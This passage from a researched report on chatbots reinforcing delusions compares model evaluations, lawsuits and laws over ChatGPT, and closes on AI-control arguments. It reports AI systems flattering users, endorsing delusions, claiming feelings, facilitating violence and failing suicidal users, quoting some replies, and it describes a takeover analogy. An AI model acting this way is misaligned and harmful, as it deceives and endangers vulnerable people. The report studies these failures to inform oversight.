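|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion | 32.3% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Relationship (romance, friendship, a unique bond) | about 22% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophancy | about 21% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Facilitating harm | about 2% | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| Discouraging harm (higher is better) | 13.2% | about 22% | 63.2% |

GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o in every row. The gap in delusional behavior was about 35 points, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points, and GPT-5.4 stayed ahead no matter which one of the 18 participants the researchers left out.

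Comparing GPT-5.4 with the original transcripts, rather than with a new run of GPT-4o, would make its improvement look about twice as large. The original replies showed delusional behavior 86.2 percent of the time, but the researchers had picked these stretches because they contained harmful replies. When they simply ran GPT-4o again, its rate fell to 50.3 percent.

Even the rerun is slightly biased, in both directions. It favors GPT-5.4 because most of the stretches were ones in which GPT-4o had behaved badly, and very few could have been chosen for a newer model's failings. It also probably makes GPT-4o look better than the version people used in the spring of 2025, because the November 2024 copy it tested is older than GG and HH and ran without ChatGPT's memory or hidden instructions. It is hard to see how the first bias could account for a gap of 35 points.

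The narrowest measure, how often a model endorsed a delusion, fell from 36.7 percent to 1.2 percent. Metaphysical talk made up most of GPT-5.4's remaining delusion score. The model also expressed romantic interest in 21.1 percent of the replies judged for it, and sometimes still claimed to have feelings. When one user reminded it of a promise to make it feel things, GPT-5.4 answered, "You made me feel what it means to be the one who is reset." The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, given the same conversation, replied that it had no feelings in the human sense.

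### Newer models were not always better

GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo in four of the table's five rows. The GPT-4o version tested dates from November 2024, so the problem began well before the updates that made the model notorious. Some of GPT-5.4's improvement only reversed this decline. Its sycophancy was roughly the same as GPT-4 Turbo's, though its rate of delusional behavior was about half of GPT-4 Turbo's.

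Google's results were mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed delusions in 59.8 percent of replies, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 32.1 percent. But in the cheaper Flash-Lite line, the rate rose from 47.7 percent to 61.9 percent from one version to the next.

The worst newer model was xAI's Grok 4.20, which endorsed delusions in 62.3 percent of replies. Three Claude models from Anthropic did so in 11.9 to 15.2 percent. Grok 4.20 also facilitated violence in 14.9 percent of the replies assessed for it, slightly more than in the original transcripts, even though the researchers had chosen those transcripts for their harmful replies.

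The researchers advise against comparing companies, because their models came out at different times. Timing matters less for GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, whose version labels suggest they date from the same week in March 2026. By then the industry had known about GPT-4o's sycophancy for almost a year, so xAI's results are a clear example of harm persisting at one company after another had reduced it.

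A developer who tracked only delusion might also misjudge Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as among the safest. It did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on the delusion group, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7 percent of the relevant replies, compared with 70 percent for GPT-5.4.

Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. The larger Qwen model's written reasoning suggests why. It often treated a conversation as creative writing or roleplay, which made almost any reply seem acceptable. In one case it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", then told a user who believed it was autonomous that spreading the story of its birth was the mission it was born for.

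*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* found a similar lack of steady progress with a different method. Researchers sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one per day of an imaginary month, from a fictional user who starts out stressed and curious about online privacy and slowly becomes psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated when each model began to treat the messages as signs of a possible mental health problem. GPT-4o took until day 22, and the two versions of GPT-5.1 took until days 7 and 14. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never did, but Claude Sonnet 4's successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did by day 6.

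Neither version of GPT-5.1 advised the user to take a break from the chatbot, even after identifying the problem. GPT-4o did so once, and the Claude 4.5 models did so on most days. This advice matters because the imaginary user's delusions were about AI itself, and a company that measures daily use has the least reason to encourage it. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the advice too early, on day 3, when the user had only mentioned poor sleep and thoughts of being watched, and the researchers counted this as a different kind of failure. Each model was tested in only one conversation, so a difference of a few days between two models could easily be chance.

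### Longer conversations

The 20-message stretches in *DelusionEval* are short compared with the conversations they came from, so the researchers gave GPT-5.4 more of the preceding conversation. With 350 extra messages, it failed to discourage self-harm 41.1 percent of the time when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0 percent.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. GPT-5.4, released more than six months later, still had this problem, but it was smaller than before. The model started from a much better baseline than GPT-4o, which failed to discourage self-harm 70 percent of the time even without the extra messages.

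The size of the rise is uncertain. The self-harm measure is based on 40 stretches of conversation from six people, and only some of those conversations had 350 earlier messages to add, so the two percentages come partly from different conversations. Across the relationship group, each additional 100 messages raised the rate by about 6 percentage points. For delusion, the increase was about 4 points. Both increases remained after the researchers accounted for how often the original chatbot had behaved the same way.

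### ChatGPT as people used it

*DelusionEval* tested OpenAI's models through the API, but most people use them in an app or on a website. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, research assistants pasted messages into ChatGPT by hand. Kimi K2, another AI model, wrote the messages while playing a trusting person drawn to unusual ideas. The study ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each had 14 conversations through the website and 14 through the API.

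Two assistants graded each reply for four negative behaviors, such as escalation and delusion reinforcement, and four positive ones, such as pushback. Each instance counted for 1 to 3 points depending on its strength, and the table shows the average total per reply.

| Setup | Negative behavior | Positive behavior |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 |
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
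| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |

On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much negative behavior as GPT-5, which is good independent evidence that replacing GPT-4o as the default made ChatGPT safer. Both models referred users to outside help about equally often, but GPT-5 timed its referrals better. GPT-4o made them mostly near the start, while GPT-5 made more of them as the conversation went on and the simulated user got worse. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and flattered the user more than it pushed back.

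Through the API, GPT-4o looked more than six times as bad as GPT-5. A researcher who used only the API would have seen roughly twice the improvement found in ChatGPT. The test used endpoints (the addresses through which developers reach a model) that OpenAI offered specifically as matches for ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the difference, including hidden instructions, safety filters and OpenAI's practice of sending some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to another model.

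The two graders often disagreed about individual replies. Their scores for total positive and negative behavior had a correlation of only 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the main results held with either grader, and also when GPT-5 was used as a third.

The study was based on the design of Spiral-Bench, an automated test by the AI researcher Sam Paech. The Decoder reported that in Spiral-Bench's first results, from August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored over 86 points, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. Such rankings depend partly on the simulated user. Tim Hua's *AI Induced Psychosis: A Shallow Investigation* (2025) notes that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with Hua's own set of simulated users.

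Test results also depend on the date. Kirgis and colleagues compared their results from early October 2025 with Spiral-Bench's from mid-August, for the same GPT-5 endpoint and the same 14 opening messages. In August the model showed about ten times as much negative behavior as positive. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. The model behaved so badly in August that it could hardly have scored 86, so that score presumably belonged to a separate version of GPT-5 that OpenAI sells to businesses and programmers.

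OpenAI said an October update helped ChatGPT recognize distress and calm conversations down, and the reversal may reflect that work. If so, the correction was real and rapid. The reversal also means that the endpoint OpenAI said matched ChatGPT was behaving badly just after the launch of the model that was supposed to fix the problem.

### What psychiatrists found

Counting behaviors doesn't always show whether a reply would help someone. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the person's condition, whereas GPT-4o tended to recommend a crisis line. She called some of GPT-5's recommendations "truly beautifully done", but said it couldn't detect harmful patterns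 over a longer conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly to users who felt addicted to chatbots.

A broader assessment, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 2025), tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 conditions, using teenagers' accounts where the companies offered them. All four had improved at responding to direct statements about suicide, but they did much worse in longer conversations where symptoms emerged gradually. When a tester who had already described symptoms of psychosis claimed to have a personal crystal ball, Gemini called it "truly remarkable". Meta AI suggested that another tester might have an eating disorder, then dropped the idea when the tester blamed an upset stomach. Claude was the hardest to distract, but Common Sense Media still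 rated the use of all four for teenagers' mental health an "unacceptable" risk.

The companies had apparently focused mostly on the failure that made headlines. Such a fix resembles what Carlsmith calls a band-aid, though teaching a chatbot to respond well to a suicidal teenager is valuable even if the chatbot still misses other illnesses.

### Products in use in 2026

The newest large test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users comes from *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Singapore's media and technology regulator. The test consisted of 960 simulated conversations through the products' public interfaces, with results labeled between May and July 2026. A model played six people of different ages who were either having suicidal thoughts or planning to act on them. GPT-5.4 then marked harmful behavior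 in each reply, such as validating a harmful belief or displacing human contact. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five such marks.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful marks |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
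| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even the two safest models received at least one mark in nearly half of their conversations. GPT-5.5 did better when the user was planning suicide than when the user only had suicidal thoughts, which fits OpenAI's emphasis on explicit danger. Grok got worse, and all of its conversations with users who were planning suicide had five or more marks. It often detected the danger but still replied harmfully, so better detection alone wouldn't fix the problem.

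Character.AI had banned minors from open-ended chats, but the 360 conversations showed that its characters still responded badly to a suicidal person, and adults could still use them. These conversations are stronger evidence than one reporter's failure to reproduce such behavior in October 2026, though the company may have improved the characters between the two tests.

The exact percentages are somewhat doubtful. Six outside experts approved most of the definitions that GPT-5.4 used as the judge, but they didn't check whether it applied them correctly, so its error rate is unknown. Only four of the six agreed with the definition of substituting for professional care, a behavior that rose sharply in companion apps when users were planning suicide. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are large enough to remain even if GPT-5.4 made many errors, but those errors could change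 the order of Character.AI, Grok and Replika.

Two other tests from late 2026 also found wide differences between models. *K-Bench* (2026), which scored simulated conversations using standards set by clinicians, found that the leading models consistently assessed several kinds of risk, while weaker systems repeatedly failed to explore them. *SimAI* (2026) used 42 simulated users and rated GPT-4o the riskiest of three models and Claude Opus 4.5 the safest, with Gemini 3 Pro in between.

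Common Sense Media tested five AI therapy apps in more than 3,100 exchanges and reported in *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) that the apps were often no safer than general chatbots.

Together, the tests support OpenAI's claim that it greatly reduced the behavior. Researchers found the improvement in real and invented conversations, through the API and on the website, and with human and automated graders. Anthropic's newer models also did well, but there is less evidence that they improved over time. The industry as a whole did not improve as much, and in 2026 a user's risk of a harmful reply depended heavily on which product they used.

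### Checking a fix from outside

An outsider trying to confirm that a company has fixed a problem would want to test the product before and after the change, under the conditions in which people use it, but none of these studies could fully do that.

Companies can change a product without notice, so a test result may describe a version that no longer exists. When Common Sense Media published its November assessment, a Meta spokesperson told Education Week (2025) that the tests predated Meta's introduction of "important updates to make AI safer for teens". That may well have been true, but a company can give this answer to almost any outside test, and the testers' only option is then to repeat the test.

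Older versions also become unavailable. OpenAI withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest, the endpoint meant to match ChatGPT's GPT-4o, six months before *DelusionEval* appeared. Once the November 2024 version is withdrawn too, outsiders probably won't be able to repeat the study's most important comparison. OpenAI could protect users by retiring a harmful model and still let approved researchers test it.

OpenAI publishes its own test results, but these cover the underlying model without the additional safeguards around it, according to *GPT-5.5 Instant*, the company's safety document for that model. This is a sensible way to check that the model doesn't depend on those safeguards, but it can't show how well the whole product works. The document also compares the new model with the latest versions of older ones, so the older models' scores may differ from those OpenAI published when it launched them.

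Outsiders can establish, often months later, that one version of a chatbot behaves better than another. They usually can't tell which change caused the improvement, whether it works for someone whose chatbot has a year of memories about them, or whether it will remain after the next update.

### From better replies to less harm

All of these tests measure what chatbots write rather than what happens to people. GPT-5.4's 15.6 percent is a share of replies in conversations that researchers chose because they had gone badly, so it isn't the share of users or ordinary conversations affected.

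A replayed conversation also can't show whether a better reply would have helped, because the user's next message in *DelusionEval* is always the one the real person wrote to the original chatbot. If GPT-5.4 questions a delusion, the user in the transcript carries on as though the model had agreed. In a live conversation, the person might have calmed down, argued, or closed the app.

Simulated users do react, but not always as people would. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, GPT-5 repeatedly urged the user to get help until the user agreed to call a crisis line. The user then kept chatting, reporting being in an ambulance and later arriving at the hospital, and GPT-5 responded encouragingly throughout. A grader could credit those replies for referring the user to help, but they don't show how often a real person would make the call.

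Fewer harmful replies probably mean less harm, though not necessarily in proportion. If one endorsement of a delusion makes the next more likely, as Mehta and colleagues' results suggest, preventing the early ones could prevent a delusional spiral. But a person who wants agreement can switch chatbots. Someone who left ChatGPT in 2026 because it had started to question their beliefs could have opened Grok, which endorsed delusions about 50 times as often in *DelusionEval*.

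## How courts, regulators and legislatures responded, and how fast

When one company makes its chatbot safer, users can still switch to a less safe one. A law can hold every company to the same standard, and a court can force an unwilling company to change. Most of the legal action over ChatGPT began in the second half of 2025. By December 2026 there had been dozens of lawsuits and a few rulings, but very little that required OpenAI to change how ChatGPT talks to people.

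### What outsiders can force a company to do

The most direct tool is an *injunction*, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A judge can issue a temporary one within days in an emergency, but will usually keep it narrow before hearing the full evidence.

*Damages* are money a defendant pays to the people it injured. They don't change the product themselves, but a company will change it if it expects that to cost less than leaving it as it is.

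Lawsuits can also uncover documents, because each side has to hand over evidence. The internal messages about Meta's AI characters became public this way. Regulators and state attorneys general can seek fines against companies that break existing laws. Legislatures can set design requirements in advance, which apply even to companies that nobody has sued.

Court, regulatory and legislative action may make the news long before the product changes. A filing shows only that someone has made an allegation, and a ruling may decide only which court will hear the case. Even an order in force may achieve little. Italy's regulator blocked Replika over missing age checks, and 26 months later it found the new checks still deficient.

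### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Adam Raine's parents filed their suit in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Seven more suits, including one by Allan Brooks, followed in California courts on November 6. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), these seven suits claimed that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative".

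The lawyers for the seven then asked the courts to put the cases before one judge. They expected OpenAI to raise the same defenses in each, and they wanted to avoid contradictory rulings in an area where higher courts had decided very little. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted the request on February 3 and covered 12 cases, including the Raines'. The combined proceeding is called JCCP 5431.

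Coordination saves work, but it delayed the Raines' case. The order paused all 12 cases until the courts assigned a judge to them, and in the meantime nobody could file motions over evidence or argue about whether the claims were legally sound. The Raines had sued ten weeks before the others and opposed coordination. OpenAI supported it and had separately asked for a pause. Most of the plaintiffs wanted coordination too, so OpenAI was not solely responsible for the delay.

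The judge who took over, Ethan Schulman, was still planning the litigation on July 24. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by then, and that lawyers told Schulman to expect 50 or more. Swift thought the litigation could last for years. Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in early August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). That was more than 11 months after the Raines sued, and a trial looked distant.

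By December 1 the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations, did not end them when he began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March, and romanticized death.

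These are allegations in a pending case. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so the conversations from late March onward would have been with a newer model. If the complaint is accurate, serious failures continued after OpenAI made the change that the earlier plaintiffs had most wanted.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut on August 5, 2025, after hundreds of hours of conversation with GPT-4o. Adams's estate sued in state court, alleging that the chatbot had reinforced Soelberg's belief that people close to him were trying to kill him. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court on December 29. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state one.

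On April 13, 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to halt the federal wrongful death suit against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the two cases could depend on different facts. A claim that OpenAI failed to warn people depends on which risks it knew about, and it might have known that ChatGPT could contribute to suicide without knowing that it could contribute to violence against others. The ruling went against OpenAI, but it decided only that the case could go ahead, a question the two sides had spent three and a half months on.

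### Whether a chatbot is a product

Much of the California litigation depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under *strict liability*, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and that this rule therefore doesn't apply. If OpenAI won that argument, the families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that it had failed to take reasonable care. In December 2026, The Focal still described the product-or-service question as a central one.

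Earlier rulings differ on whether apps and platforms are products. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, the judge treated the app as a product for claims about specific design features. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) discusses this ruling alongside two social media cases. In one, a California judge found Facebook more like a service than a product. In the other, a federal judge declined to classify whole platforms and looked at their features one by one. All three decisions came from trial courts, so none binds Schulman.

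Under product law, courts also ask whether the maker could have used a safer design, which is close to asking whether a remedy was available. OpenAI could base a defense on how these models work, since it's hard to point to a defect in a system that nobody programmed line by line. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses one word over another.

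The families can instead point to choices OpenAI made around the model. The Raines' complaint alleges that the company already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that is right, at least one remedy was already available. Internal documents and expert testimony could settle the matter better than anything now public, and producing that evidence may be the most useful thing the lawsuits do, whoever wins.

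### An order in four days

One court acted quickly. A woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI on April 9, 2026, over an ex-boyfriend who had been stalking her. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), written by her lawyers at Edelson PC, describes how he spiraled into delusion and became convinced that he had cured sleep apnea. He allegedly used ChatGPT to encode a death threat and to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

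Police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony charges, including communicating a bomb threat. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, then ordered his release on April 8 because the state had taken too long to transfer him there.

On April 13 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's accounts suspended until a hearing on May 6 and to give his chat logs to Doe's lawyers by April 17. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation.

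The events Doe describes began more than seven months earlier. She says that OpenAI's safety system flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity around August 28, 2025, and deactivated his account. OpenAI upheld the deactivation when he appealed, then reversed it the next day and apologized to him for the inconvenience. On November 13, Doe reported him by name to OpenAI as her stalker. The company replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more.

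The August flag is weak evidence that OpenAI knew about the stalking. It concerned weapons, and a staff member who reviewed the account concluded the suspension was a mistake. Doe's lawyers also interpreted some of the evidence in the most alarming way. They presented a conversation called "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of violent planning, but law professor Eugene Volokh thought it probably referred to the man's theories about sleep apnea in pregnancy.

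The delay after the November report is much harder to explain. Doe's lawyers included OpenAI's reply to that report in their application. If the reply is genuine, someone at the company knew of the allegation by November 14. In that case, the correction lag was 145 days, and it ended only when a lawyer called.

Volokh argued in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) that Kahn's order raised serious free-speech concerns, because the man was not a party to the case and could not defend his access to ChatGPT. OpenAI made a similar argument at the hearing. But Volokh also pointed out that the company was free to cut him off without an order, so the law did not prevent it from acting in November.

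The order came quickly partly because it required so little of OpenAI. The company had already suspended the account, and Kahn only barred it from restoring the account again. Doe also wants OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from providing therapy or writing diagnostic-style reports about identifiable people, and to add safeguards against reinforcing delusions, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). The emergency order included none of these changes, which would affect every user.

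### Attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on September 11, 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and xAI, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from user engagement. The companies had to answer, but the FTC used its power to conduct studies, which doesn't let it fine companies or make them change their products. An earlier study under the same power, on social media and video services, took almost four years, from December 2020 to the published report in September 2024.

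In December 2025 more than 40 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to undergo outside audits that the auditors could publish freely, warn users who had received harmful replies from a chatbot, and keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions. An audit could verify a fix, and the last request addressed the way OpenAI had chosen HH. The letter gave the companies until January 16, 2026, to commit to the changes, but it was not an order, and a company that ignored it risked only a later lawsuit.

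On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing the company and Sam Altman of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The state wants damages, changes to OpenAI's practices and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). State prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation after reading conversations a gunman had with ChatGPT before a shooting at Florida State University, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. In a private suit over the shooting, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports.

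On October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the eight complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. Some allegations, including those about bad tax advice and AI agents that break into computers, have nothing to do with mental health.

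Adam Raine's parents have to show that ChatGPT contributed to his death, and causation is the hardest question in the private cases. The states can instead sue over false claims of safety and try to show that OpenAI misled consumers. Italy's regulator could similarly act against Replika without proving that the app had hurt anyone.

OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack. It said it wanted rules for the whole industry and "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company has an interest in saying so, but in the 2026 tests its models did far better with suicidal users than Grok or Character.AI's characters did.

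The states are asking for penalties and court-ordered safeguards, as Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports. They may wait a long time for either. When 42 attorneys general brought similar claims against Meta in 2023, Meta did not settle until August 2026.

### What the New York and California laws require

New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to a crisis service. Companies must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

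California's law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires chatbot companies to have a procedure for suicidal users and to publish it on their websites. If a reasonable person might mistake a chatbot for a human, the company must say that it isn't one. Users the company knows to be minors must get a reminder every three hours to take a break. The company must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

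Both laws define companion chatbots broadly enough that they arguably cover ChatGPT as well as apps such as Replika. They make it harder for a company to launch a companion without a plan for suicidal users, which would have been an improvement in 2023. But neither sets a standard for how often the plan has to work, and neither addresses sycophancy or delusions. Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for 14 hours a day. Under New York's rule, he would have received four or five reminders a day that it wasn't human, but they wouldn't have told him that his formula was worthless, which is what he needed to hear.

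From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These reports will be useful because outsiders have had to rely on whatever figures OpenAI chose to publish. But the counts don't measure whether the referrals helped, and by OpenAI's own account Adam Raine received many before he died.

A product can apparently do badly even with the New York and California laws in force, as Character.AI's characters did in Liao and colleagues' 2026 tests. Those results don't prove that the company broke either law. A character could give the required crisis number and still make things worse, and the researchers were mostly in Singapore, so they may not have seen the American version of the app. As for enforcement, the nine state suits against OpenAI rest mainly on older consumer protection, privacy and liability laws, and none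 of the nine states is New York or California.

### From first report to binding requirement

The table shows the time from the first public report of a harm to a law or order that a company had to obey. For delusions, the count starts with a May 2025 *Rolling Stone* article about people whose relatives had developed spiritual fantasies with ChatGPT's help.

| Harm | First public report | Binding requirement | Lag |
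|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide after using a companion app | Late March 2023: *La Libre* reports a death | November 5, 2025: New York's law takes effect | About 31 months |
| Suicide after using a companion app | Late March 2023: *La Libre* reports a death | January 1, 2026: California's law takes effect | About 33 months |
| Delusions reinforced by ChatGPT | May 2025: *Rolling Stone* article | None in either state's law | Almost 19 months by December 1, 2026 |
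| Suicide after using ChatGPT | August 26, 2025: Raine's parents sue | Coordinated lawsuits still pending | Over 15 months by December 1, 2026 |
| Stalking with ChatGPT's help | April 9, 2026: Doe sues | April 13, 2026: order to keep the accounts suspended | 4 days |

The first two lags would be shorter if counted from a later event. American legislators may not have heard of a death in Belgium, and counting from Garcia's lawsuit in October 2024, New York took about 12 months and California about 14, which is quick for a legislature. If New York's law covers ChatGPT, OpenAI also had to have a crisis procedure only 71 days after the Raines sued, though the state had passed the law that May, before anyone outside the family's circle knew of the case.

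### Whether the threat of liability was enough

A defender of the legal system could say that these lags are the wrong measure because companies don't wait for a verdict. They expect a lawsuit, estimate what it might cost, and change the product, so a case that takes five years to decide can still lead to a correction in five weeks.

There is good evidence that lawsuits and legislation led companies to make changes no court had ordered. OpenAI published its plans for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and it launched parental controls the following month. Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for minors 16 days after California's governor signed Senate Bill 243, while it was still fighting Garcia's case. OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4o on January 29, 2026, one day before the hearing on coordinating the lawsuits, and the families' lawyers thought their cases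 had forced the decision.

The lawsuit only partly explains these changes. OpenAI could not have devised its safeguards in a day, and its safety team had been working on protections for vulnerable users since at least June. The lawsuit may have sped up the announcement more than the work itself. The timing of the January decision could easily be a coincidence, since the company also had falling use and better models to consider.

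Despite the threat of liability, OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to subscribers for 171 days after the Raines sued, and for 99 days after seven more plaintiffs blamed the same model. The threat seems to have been most effective in cases involving minors or explicit talk of suicide, where a jury would be most sympathetic, and less effective in cases involving adults with delusions.

Its effect on other companies was also uneven. xAI received both the FTC's order and the letter from the attorneys general, yet Grok 4.20, released in 2026, endorsed delusions more often than any other newer model in *DelusionEval*. This suggests that a general fear of being sued is not enough to make a company correct its models.

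Part of the explanation is that companies rarely expect to pay for all the harm they cause. Let *H* be the harm that a safeguard would prevent, *C* what the safeguard would cost the company, and *s* the share of the harm that the company expects to pay for. A company that cares only about money will add the safeguard when:

*s* × *H* > *C*

Suppose that a safeguard would prevent $100 million worth of harm and cost $30 million in lost business. It is clearly worth having. But if the company expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, doing nothing will cost it $20 million, and it will leave the safeguard out. (The numbers are invented.)

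With chatbots, *s* is probably low. Someone who never connects a breakdown with a chatbot won't sue, and a plaintiff may be unable to prove the connection. The Human Line Project lists 414 cases, more than 12 times the number of coordinated lawsuits. A company can also run out of money, as Character Technologies did in October 2026. But bad publicity and punitive damages can cost a company more than the harm it caused, which may be why OpenAI changed as much as it did in response to a handful of lawsuits.

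The threat also depends on what courts eventually decide. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case declined to dismiss it on free-speech grounds, which showed every chatbot company that it might have to face a jury. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that in March 2026 juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors, which must have made the threat more credible. If Schulman accepts that ChatGPT is a service, or a higher court decides that a chatbot's replies are protected speech, companies will have less to fear, and some may undo changes that no court or law required.

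## How far the chatbot cases bear on more dangerous failures

Pessimists and optimists about AI can both find support in the chatbot cases. Nate Soares sees the cases as a warning about much more powerful systems. He argued that Adam Raine's death pointed to a fundamental problem with controlling AI, because OpenAI had not wanted ChatGPT to behave that way (Milmo 2025, *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*). An optimist could reply that OpenAI greatly reduced the behavior within a year and could have switched the model off at any time.

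Soares's lesson is about the models, whereas the argument from the chatbot record is mostly about people. That argument's conclusion is that plans for more dangerous systems should not count on failures being corrected. All four of its premises are open to objection.

### Known harms and available remedies

The first premise, that people knew about the harms, holds better for some periods than for others. The strange emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March 2025 were only a weak warning, so the argument is stronger if it rests on other delays, which ignorance can't explain. Character.AI let minors keep talking to its characters for a year after Megan Garcia sued. Altman said in October 2025 that GPT-4o was harming some users, yet subscribers could choose it until February 2026. If the reply that Jane Doe's lawyers filed is genuine, OpenAI called her report extremely serious 145 days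 before it suspended her stalker's account.

In all three cases, the company also had a remedy available all along and eventually used it. But if a company could have stopped the behavior and preferred not to, the behavior starts to look like a business decision. Meta's written rules allowed romantic conversations with children, and OpenAI chose HH because users liked it and came back to it more often. Carlsmith's argument is about unintended behavior, but some of what the chatbots did was closer to what their makers had asked for.

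This objection is right about Meta's rules, which are little evidence of whether engineers can control what they train. The rules are still some evidence about correction, because the catastrophe Carlsmith describes also depends on business decisions. He worries more about systems so useful in testing that people release them despite the risk than about systems plainly failing to do what their makers want, which he doesn't expect anyone to release deliberately.

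Carlsmith illustrates this with imaginary chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be much cleverer than humans. They will design vaccines or plan a winning election campaign in return for food and entertainment, but in some circumstances they would seize power. The scientists keep them in a laboratory at first. Carlsmith thinks people would find it harder and harder to leave them there, because someone would always want their help to stop a pandemic or beat a rival.

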